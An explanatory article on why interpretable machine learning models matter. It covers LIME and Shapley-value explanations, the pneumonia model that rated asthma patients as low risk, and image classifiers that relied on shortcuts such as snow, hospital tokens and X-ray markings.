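# Why interpretable machine learning models matter for safety, reliability and acting on real-world outcomes

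## What an interpretable model is, and why people want one

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer works out from past data and applies to new cases. It turns facts about a case, called inputs or features, into a prediction. For example, a model might use the words of an email to estimate the probability that it is spam, or a borrower's income and debts to estimate the probability of repayment. A model is interpretable if it is simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it gets from the inputs to the prediction. Models that people cannot follow, either because they are too complicated or because their owners keep them secret, are called black boxes.

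Models now help decide which emails reach an inbox, who gets credit and whom people get the chance to date. Fast Forward Labs, an applied research company in New York, used those examples to open a 2017 report meant to persuade businesses to care how their models work. The company announced the report in a post on 2 August that year, *New Research on Interpretability* (2017). The edition online today, Cloudera Fast Forward's *Interpretability* (2020), is a re-release from April 2020, after the software company Cloudera had bought the group.

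The argument for interpretable models combines three claims. The first is that customers, regulators and the business itself can more easily trust a model to be safe and non-discriminatory if they can see how it makes decisions. The second is that an engineer who can read a model will spot glaring faults and fix them, while the owner of a black box has to work largely by trial and error. The third is that knowing the reasons for a prediction can help people change the outcome. A business that knows why a model expects a customer to leave, or an engine to fail, may be able to prevent it, and a borrower who knows the reason for a low credit score may be able to raise it.

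Any of these could be true while the others are false. An explanation can make a bank clerk more comfortable with a model without fixing any of its faults. An explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to a borrower. Not every model needs explaining. Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* gives the example of software that reads addresses on envelopes. Engineers know from years of experience that it works, and nobody hopes to learn about addresses from it.

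### What a good test score misses

If a model predicts well, why would anyone need to look inside? The answer depends on how engineers measure "well".

An engineer trains a model by giving a computer past cases with known outcomes. The computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the predictions fit those outcomes. A very flexible model can fit them perfectly by memorising the cases but still predict new ones badly, a problem called overfitting. The standard guard against it is validation, in which the engineer trains the model on perhaps 80% of the data and tests it on the remaining 20%.

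Validation catches memorisation but misses a fault that runs through the whole dataset, because engineers usually split the data at random, so the held-back 20% has the same quirks as the 80% used for training. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines a photo collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier could learn that orange means basketball and score very well on held-back photos from the same collection, but it would fail on a pumpkin. A pattern like this is called a shortcut because it predicts well in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use.

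Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using an old collection of newsgroup messages. It got 94.0% of the held-back posts right, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and has nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers then removed many such words by hand and trained a second version, which got 88.6% of the held-back posts right. Anyone going by these scores would have picked the first version. But on 819 web pages per subject gathered from elsewhere, the first version got 57.3% right, close to chance, and the second got 69.0%.

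Ribeiro and colleagues also showed lists of the most influential words to people hired online who had no training in machine learning. Most could tell which version of the classifier would do better in the real world. Others improved the bad version by removing words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds of this, each taking under four minutes, the classifier did much better on the outside pages. This is good evidence for the error-checking claim, but the conditions were favourable, because the researchers were testing their own explanation method and the fault was one that a layperson recognises on sight. A shortcut that looks like sensible medical or financial reasoning would be harder to spot.

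### One word for several aims

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) starts from the dictionary definition of "interpret", which is "to explain or to present in understandable terms". Financial regulators use a similar definition. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and like the dictionary definition, it doesn't specify what the explanation is for.

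Lipton complains that researchers rarely specify what they want from interpretability. In the literature, he found people wanting it so that they could trust a model, discover causes, know whether the model would still work when conditions changed, give a human decision-maker more information, or check that decisions were fair. A method that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another. Even "trust" has several meanings. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, an explanation may provide that feeling without any practical benefit. Interpretability is useful under a third meaning, where the training data differ from the real task and somebody has to judge whether the model will do that task properly.

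Models can be interpretable in different ways, just as people want interpretable models for different reasons. Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person could take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. In a weaker sense, a model is transparent if each part has a plain meaning. A simple weighted sum usually meets both definitions, but one with ten thousand inputs doesn't meet the strict one, and a small neural network (a model built from many layered calculations) might be easier to understand. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense.

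When a model is a black box, a separate method can explain its decisions afterwards. These post hoc explanations may be global, describing how the whole model behaves, or local, giving the reasons for one decision. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, but nothing guarantees that it does. Lipton warns that people may, deliberately or not, tune post hoc explanations to be plausible but misleading. He points out that humans already give misleading explanations of their own decisions. Employers and colleges have attributed their choices to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or sex. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and argues against relying on post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions at all.

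### A loan model that a person can read

Cloudera Fast Forward illustrates interpretability with a lender that predicts repayment from income and loan size. Here is a slightly larger model of the same type, with invented numbers and with money in thousands of dollars:

log-odds of repayment = 1.0 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × loan − 0.8 × missed payments

The odds of repayment are the probability that the borrower repays divided by the probability that the borrower does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A score of 0 means even odds, or a 50% chance of repayment. In general, the probability of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^−score). The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above.

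An applicant who earns $40,000, wants to borrow $30,000 and has missed two payments gets a score of 1.0 + 2.0 − 3.0 − 1.6 = −1.6. That corresponds to a 17% chance of repayment, so the lender refuses the loan.

The coefficients, the fixed numbers that multiply each input, show the direction of each effect, which is the same for every applicant. A higher income never lowers the score, whatever the loan size or payment history. One missed payment lowers the score as much as $8,000 of extra borrowing or $16,000 less income, and it multiplies any applicant's odds of repayment by e^−0.8, or about 0.45. The coefficients also let us calculate exactly how far this refused applicant fell short. Asking for $14,000 instead of $30,000 would bring the score up to 0.

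Each missed payment changes the score by the same amount, but its effect on the probability depends on the applicant's other inputs. With one missed payment instead of two, this applicant's chance rises from 17% to 31%, while for someone who already scores 3.2, one fewer missed payment raises it only from 96% to 98%. The size of a coefficient alone also doesn't show how important an input is, because it depends on the input's units. If the lender recorded income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the coefficient would shrink from 0.05 to 0.00005 and every prediction would stay the same.

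The equation does not show cause and effect. The −0.8 means that, among past borrowers with equal incomes and loans, those with more missed payments repaid less often. Wiping a missed payment from someone's record would not necessarily make that person more likely to repay, because the missed payments may be a symptom of unstable work, which would remain. Borrowing less, by contrast, plausibly does make a loan easier to repay. Missed payments and loan size enter the equation in the same way, so judging whether changing either one would affect repayment requires knowledge from outside the model.

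The sign of a coefficient can depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, vaccination might appear to raise or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People can also improve their credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Molnar describes a loan applicant who learns that a third credit card hurts the score, cancels the card, gets the loan and then takes out a new card. A perfectly readable model can therefore support error-checking very well and still mislead anyone who wants to act on it.

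Additive models, which replace each straight line with a curve, keep much of this readability. Many lenders and hospitals use models that have none of it, such as random forests, which combine the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. A random forest has no coefficients to inspect, so people have to explain it by observing how its predictions change when the inputs change.

### How LIME explains a black box

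The simplest way to see how a model responds is to change one input. Cloudera Fast Forward describes a consumer website, Credit Karma, that lets users test how such changes would affect their own credit score. Opening the same new card can affect two people's scores quite differently, so no single rule describes the whole model, but each user can learn how the card would affect their own score.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, automates the idea. For the refused applicant above, facing a random forest instead of an equation, it would go like this:

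1. Generate several thousand imaginary applicants by randomly varying the real one's income, loan and missed payments. (For an email, delete random words; for a photo, grey out random patches.)
2. Run each imaginary applicant through the black box and record the prediction.
3. Give each one a weight according to how closely it resembles the real applicant. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real case and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
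4. Fit a simple linear model to those predictions, so as to make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible, and limit how many inputs it may use.
5. Read the coefficients of the simple model as the reasons for the decision.

LIME needs no access to a model's internal workings, and it can work well. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on models that used at most ten inputs for any case, so they knew which inputs mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Cloudera Fast Forward went further, writing that LIME offers "a local explanation that is correct".

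LIME fits a straight line to a model that may bend sharply even close to the applicant, in which case no straight-line explanation is faithful, as its inventors acknowledged. The width of the neighbourhood is also a matter of judgement. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to the model's local slopes, but also that an unlucky choice of width can set the coefficient of an important input to zero, so that the input disappears from the explanation. And because LIME generates its imaginary applicants at random, two runs on the same case can give different reasons. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues list this instability among five recurring faults that many LIME variants try to repair.

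### How Shapley values divide a prediction

The main alternative to LIME uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. The share of profit one employee deserves is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of the others. To explain a prediction, the same calculation is applied with inputs in place of employees and the model's output in place of profit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a general method called SHAP.

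The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose a black box gives a typical applicant a 70% chance of repayment. Substituting our applicant's large loan changes nothing, and neither does substituting the two missed payments, but making both changes brings the chance down to 30%. If the loan goes in first, the missed payments get the blame for the whole 40-point drop. If the missed payments go in first, the loan does. The Shapley value averages over both orders and assigns 20 points to each. For d inputs the formula is

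φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The results always add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of sharing out the prediction has this property along with two other reasonable ones.

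A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the method has to substitute another value, called the baseline. For a linear model with unrelated inputs, each Shapley value is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, which makes the effect of the baseline easy to see. The table shows two explanations of the refused applicant's score of −1.6, each using a different invented baseline.

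| Input | Against an average applicant (income 60, loan 20, 0.5 missed payments; score 1.6) | Against a modest borrower (income 30, loan 10, no missed payments; score 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 40 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Loan of 30 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 missed payments | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Total | −3.2 | −3.1 |

Both columns use the same model, applicant and arithmetic, but income is a reason for the refusal in one and counts in the applicant's favour in the other. Chen and colleagues give a starker example, in which the baseline sets every input to zero. If the model codes men as 0, being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction. If men are instead coded as 1, and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, being male contributes −10. As the title of Sundararajan and Najmi's *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) indicates, there is more than one way to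 explain a model with Shapley values.

Averaging over many real people instead of using one baseline helps, but it leaves open how to handle correlated inputs. One version fills in missing inputs without regard to those present, so it describes what the model uses. Another fills them in with values that fit the inputs present, which spreads credit among related inputs. Chen and colleagues describe a model of death risk that did not use body mass index, yet the second version gave body mass index high importance because it tracks arm circumference and blood pressure. That might be useful to an auditor looking for hidden stand-ins for race, but it would be strange to tell a patient that body mass index was important to a prediction that didn't use it.

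The full calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because the number of groups doubles with each extra input, and twenty inputs already require more than a million. Common tools therefore sample some of the groups and estimate the rest. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much such explanations change, using a random forest that predicts from US census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Without changing the forest, Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, under six different banding schemes. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested, but for between 45% and 94% of them, the amount that SHAP attributed to age shifted substantially with no change of class. Some of that shift is legitimate, since the forest was receiving a different age. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent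 than SHAP when Patel ran it again. The ranking of the inputs barely changed under either method, so in this test at least, the order of the inputs deserved more confidence than the amounts attributed to them.

Explanations may not help the people who read them. In the best recent test, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with a model's score and one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, or with no explanation. Across 3,735 reviews, none of the eight kinds made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, though the explanations did make the reviewers more confident.

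## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Explanations did not improve the fraud reviewers' decisions, but in a 1990s medical project, one readable rule led researchers to give up their most accurate model.

The project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to cut the cost of treating pneumonia, a lung infection, by finding patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In 1994 hospital treatment cost about $7,500 per patient, and home treatment at most $421. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a plan for doctors to consult a model when they were unsure whether to admit a patient. The model would have to be right almost every time it classified a patient as low-risk. The team's clinicians would accept a death rate of about 1% in that group.

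The team trained several kinds of model on past patients' records, including a neural network and logistic regression, which is a weighted sum like the loan equation above. They also used a program that writes if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk".

The neural networks predicted best. On one of the project's datasets, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the same figures for predicting death or severe complications in 686 test patients. The gap exaggerates the network's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on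 800 patients but got worse with 1,601, possibly because of how the team selected its inputs. The readable rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's score. On the project's other, larger dataset, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02.

### The asthma rule

The rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the neural networks, describes this in a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The team asked its doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger for anyone with pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and treated them so aggressively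 that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that rated them as low risk might have led doctors to send them home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, which they could have addressed by, for example, retraining it without asthma patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, and there they could change one weight from negative to positive. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned, and went ahead only with models they could read. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have rated them as low-risk too, and the researchers had found no rule that would have alerted them.

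This account of the decision comes from Caruana and was published about two decades later. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) supports part of it, describing neural networks as weak in that people can hardly inspect what they have learned or add medical knowledge to them. But the 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, never mentions the asthma rule. It gives a preliminary estimate that following a neural network's advice could save the United States almost $1.5 billion a year.

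### Replacing straight lines with curves

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger dataset. It held 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, with 46 features each, and 10.86% of the patients had died. This time the researchers used generalized additive models (GAMs), which statisticians invented in the 1980s and which give each input a curve instead of a coefficient. An extended version, called GA2M, adds some terms that depend on two inputs at once:

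log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a two-input term that people can view as a heat map. A GAM leaves out the last sum. The best-known current version is Microsoft's free Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), whose training procedure Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe. In outline, the computer does the following:

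1. It takes one input, fits a very small decision tree to the errors that the model still makes, and adds a little of the result to that input's curve.
2. It does the same for the next input, and goes round all the inputs many times.
3. It freezes the curves and ranks all pairs of inputs by how well each pair accounts for the remaining errors.
4. It adds the best pairs to the model.
5. It repeats the process on different random samples of the patients and averages the results.

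With 46 features, there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues tested different numbers of pairs on held-back data and kept 10, so the model had 56 terms. They averaged 100 versions of it and used the spread between versions as a rough error bar for every point on every curve.

On 4,352 test patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, a random forest 0.846, the GAM 0.854 and the GA2M 0.857. The GA2M's lead of 0.014 over logistic regression means that, out of 1,000 random pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, it gave the patient who died the higher risk in about 14 more pairs. Most of this lead seems to come from the curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each measurement into bands, such as ages 18–39 and 40–54. When the researchers gave the GA2M the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

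So the readable model was no less accurate here, though the credit data discussed later provide a separate test. In one heart-disease benchmark that Liyanage and Thayasivam cite, an EBM scored 0.898, plain logistic regression scored 0.895, and XGBoost, a popular black box built from many decision trees, scored 0.851.

### Reading and editing a term

Each term adds to or subtracts from a patient's log-odds of death. Every patient starts at about −2.1, the log-odds for the average death rate of 10.86%. Being under 50 contributes −0.27, being 70 contributes nothing, and being 86 contributes +0.35. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which multiplies the odds of death by at least 2.7. If nothing else about them is unusual, a 40-year-old has a score of −2.37, or about an 8.5% risk, and an 86-year-old with such a fever has −2.1 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.75, or about 32%. Unlike the LIME and Shapley explanations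 in the previous section, this breakdown is exact, because the model computes its score by adding up these terms.

The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. An editor can fix this by setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other terms. During training, the researchers shift every term to average zero across the patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

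The model contained other suspicious terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later said the same of heart disease. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about these conditions. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients get care earlier and doctors treat them more aggressively, but they had not checked.

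This explanation may not hold for chest pain. The 2015 paper calls the input "history of chest pain", but the corresponding entry in the 1997 description of the same dataset is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If the input records pleuritic pain, the model's term for it may reflect the type of pneumonia more than whether patients were already seeing a heart specialist. People rely on a curve's label to interpret it, so a wrong label can make a mistaken explanation sound convincing.

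The heart-rate curve showed high risk for very slow and very fast hearts but nothing informative between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where most healthy people are. No patient had a recorded value in that range, and 91% had a recorded heart rate of zero. The 1997 paper had already explained that the database recorded a measurement as zero if it was either normal or missing. Someone who reads the curve can see that a hospital must not give this model a true heart rate of 80, because no data support the prediction there. Similarly, a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, lowered the predicted risk, probably in part because doctors skip the test for patients who look healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, the meaning of that input would change.

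Editing tools now let people change such curves by hand. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes one and gives a hypothetical example in which doctors use it on the pneumonia data. The age curve drops after 100, where there are few patients, so the doctors raise it to the level of the neighbouring ages. They also smooth out a steep rise between 81 and 87. The first edit is easy to defend, but the second could hide a real effect. Caruana and colleagues had noticed a jump at 86 and wondered whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or whether the jump was an accident of the data.

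### Why the test score could not reveal the fault

Past pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, so an insurer would be right to use this pattern to predict deaths under existing care. The pattern was wrong only for deciding whom to send home, because sending asthma patients home would take away the care that had lowered their death rate.

The held-back test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the pattern held for them too. On such a test, one of Ambrosino and colleagues' rule sets classified 1,521 of the 4,352 patients as low-risk, and only 15 of those died, which met the clinicians' 1% standard. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, so the figure is not direct evidence of how many would have died at home.

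Tests at other hospitals would probably not have revealed the asthma problem either. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) calls for testing medical models on outside data as well as making them interpretable. Outside data can expose a pattern specific to one hospital, but treating asthma patients urgently is good practice everywhere, and the pneumonia records already covered 23 US states. Repairing the model can even lower its test score because, as Caruana points out in a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, models score better on the test when they get these patterns "right".

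The researchers knew about the general danger without inspecting any model. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues wrote that their approach assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal test would be to assign patients to hospital or home at random, but they rejected this as unethical because it would send some severely ill people home. They suggested instead choosing at random which doctors could use the model, then comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. The 2005 paper cites much better evidence of safety than an AUC: a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors the output of a death-risk model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

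The 2005 study included people treated at home as well as in hospital. Its network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of them had a bad outcome. However, 132 of the 394 had actually been in hospital, and the researchers still had to assume that they would have done just as well at home. The readable rule identified asthma patients as a group for whom that assumption was probably false.

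### How many terms can a person check?

Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to question a rule that asthma protects people from pneumonia. But it took doctors to explain the rule, and finding a less obvious fault would take medical knowledge. Someone also has to look at the right term, which is harder in a large model. The rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested in 1997 contained between 90 and 427 rules each, and few doctors would study 400 rules even though each one was readable.

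A handful of rules is much easier to inspect. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts reviewed seven rules that a program had learned for flagging patients in trouble. They understood the rules easily and judged all but one reasonable and useful, though they found some too general. The simplicity limited coverage, and the seven rules caught only 56 of the 166 flagged entries in the data.

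Caruana and colleagues also built a much larger GA2M to predict whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 features from about 196,000 patients and had 4,456 terms. It predicted as well as the best black box they tried, but they did not try to present the whole model. Instead, they showed the six terms that most raised the predicted risk for each of three patients. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the top four terms were overlapping counts of earlier hospital stays.

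The researchers argue that a doctor can still understand an individual prediction because often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. That may be true, but a list of the terms that raise risk most is a poor way to find other errors like the asthma one. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, so it would have been near the bottom of the list. Ranking terms by their importance to the whole model can also miss such errors, because a term that affects few patients can rank low and still be dangerous for them.

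Recent clinical work often relies on this kind of summary. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) describes an XGBoost model trained to predict deaths among 2,353 intensive-care stays. Its AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.823 for logistic regression, but the margins of error overlapped widely because there were only 191 deaths. The SHAP summary ranked age, low blood oxygen, blood urea nitrogen, lactate and breathing rate as the most influential inputs, and the researchers judged this clinically coherent. The pneumonia model would probably have passed the same check, since its most important input was also age.

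### Does deleting the term solve the problem?

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a research team that included a physician removed the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. The team called the edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk.

The problem is confounding, in which a third factor distorts the apparent link between two others. Asthma itself makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also led to faster and more intensive treatment, which made death less likely. The model had no input for treatment, so its asthma term combined the two effects. Setting that term to zero removes both effects, so the model treats patients with asthma like otherwise similar patients without it, although the doctors believed that they were at higher risk.

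Caruana warns against deleting the asthma column before training. Other inputs, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, are more common among people with asthma. Without the asthma column, some of the benefit of intensive treatment would be attributed to those inputs, where it would be much harder to spot. Caruana therefore advises keeping every suspect input during training, so that the unwanted pattern shows up under the input it belongs to, and editing the model afterwards.

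This helps, but correlated inputs can still carry part of the effect, because the procedure cycles through the inputs and lets each one account for some of the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma adds −0.5 to a patient's score and wheezing adds −0.2, only because so many wheezing patients had asthma and got intensive care. With a baseline of −2.1, a patient with both has a score of −2.8, or a 5.7% risk. Deleting the asthma term raises the score to −2.3, or 9.1%, which is still below the average of 10.9%. If the patient's true risk at home were 20%, the edited model's estimate would still be far too low, even though the model would appear to have been fixed. The editing tool in *Interpretability, Then What?* shows correlated features during an edit, which can alert the editor to the problem, but someone still has to decide how much of each term to remove.

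An automated repair can leave the same doubt. Liyanage and Thayasivam ran a search for EBM settings that rewarded good income predictions and penalised any gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, and the AUC hardly changed. But other demographic inputs can stand in for sex, so its lower rank doesn't show that the gap closed. They did not try this on their heart-disease data, because sex is medically relevant there.

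*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by using Shapley values to measure how much each input distorts an estimate of a treatment's effect. Ordinary explanations of a risk model identify the inputs that drive the predicted risk. An input can distort the estimate only if it is related to both the treatment and the outcome, so an analyst would need records of who received which treatment. The pneumonia dataset covered only people in hospital, so no analysis of it alone could show how patients with asthma would have fared at home. Anyone who changes the asthma term has to take the new value from medical knowledge or other data.

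## Image classifiers that relied on the wrong part of the picture

The pneumonia researchers could find the asthma rule because every input had a name. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. An X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these models, has 50,176 of them. People who want to know what an image classifier relies on usually use a post hoc heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the output.

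### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a flawed classifier of wolves and huskies. They wanted to test whether explanations help people notice a shortcut. They picked 20 training photos so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

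The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on photos of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations, which showed the patches that most influenced each prediction, and answered again.

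| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the study had no control group, so some students might have changed their answers just because they were asked the same questions twice. The study also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so we don't know whether explanations would have lowered trust in a good one too. And the shortcut was easy to spot, since nearly half the students had named snow before seeing any explanation.

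Later work sometimes describes the fault as accidental. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) calls the case a classic example of a model that learned to use snow because most of its wolf photos "happened to include snowy scenes". The original experiment shows that people can spot a deliberately planted fault, which is weaker evidence than finding an accidental one.

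### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Researchers soon found medical image classifiers using shortcuts that nobody had planted. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-back X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

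Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network that can identify which hospital an X-ray came from can use that to predict the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC measures how often a random patient with pneumonia is ranked above a random patient without it. In about 73% of such pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so ranking by hospital gets them right. In most other pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the ranking is no better than chance. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH data.

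The researchers then tested this explanation by drawing several training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on data from those hospitals and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on data from those hospitals and 0.641 on data from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network was using the hospital as a clue.

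An outside test revealed this fault, and the heatmaps came afterwards. The heatmaps were for a different network, which the researchers had trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This showed one way that a network could recognise the hospital, but not what the pneumonia network had used.

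Covering up the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A network could also distinguish X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The researchers did not know why until they looked through the images and found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours.

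### COVID-19 models that relied on markings

In 2020 several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another, so a network could tell the two groups apart by any consistent difference between the collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind by combining 408 COVID-19 images, most of them cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 NIH images of patients without the disease. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, trained a network on each dataset, and tested each network on the other dataset.

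DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), describes the study more fully. The first network's AUC fell from 0.992 on data like its training data to 0.76 on the other dataset, and the second network's fell from 0.995 to 0.70. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over chance.

This time the heatmaps helped find the cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, arrows, and the markers that show which side of the patient is which. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the markers by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In the image without the disease, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to about 50%. In the image with the disease, they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still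 corresponds to nearly 99%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect.

The researchers cropped every X-ray to its central 75% to remove the text markers and retrained the network, but its performance on outside data did not improve. DeGrave suggests that the network switched to other clues, much as a model can still capture part of the asthma effect through wheezing after the asthma term is deleted. Training on a dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period gave an AUC of 0.80 on outside data, compared with 0.70 for the Spanish dataset above, even though it had only about a twentieth as many images.

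Some of the earlier COVID-19 teams had also used heatmaps, but having an explanation method was evidently not enough to catch shortcuts. These teams published between one and three heatmaps each and reported no sign of a shortcut. DeGrave suspects that at least one of their networks did rely on shortcuts, because a network with the same design, trained on similar data, did much worse on outside images.

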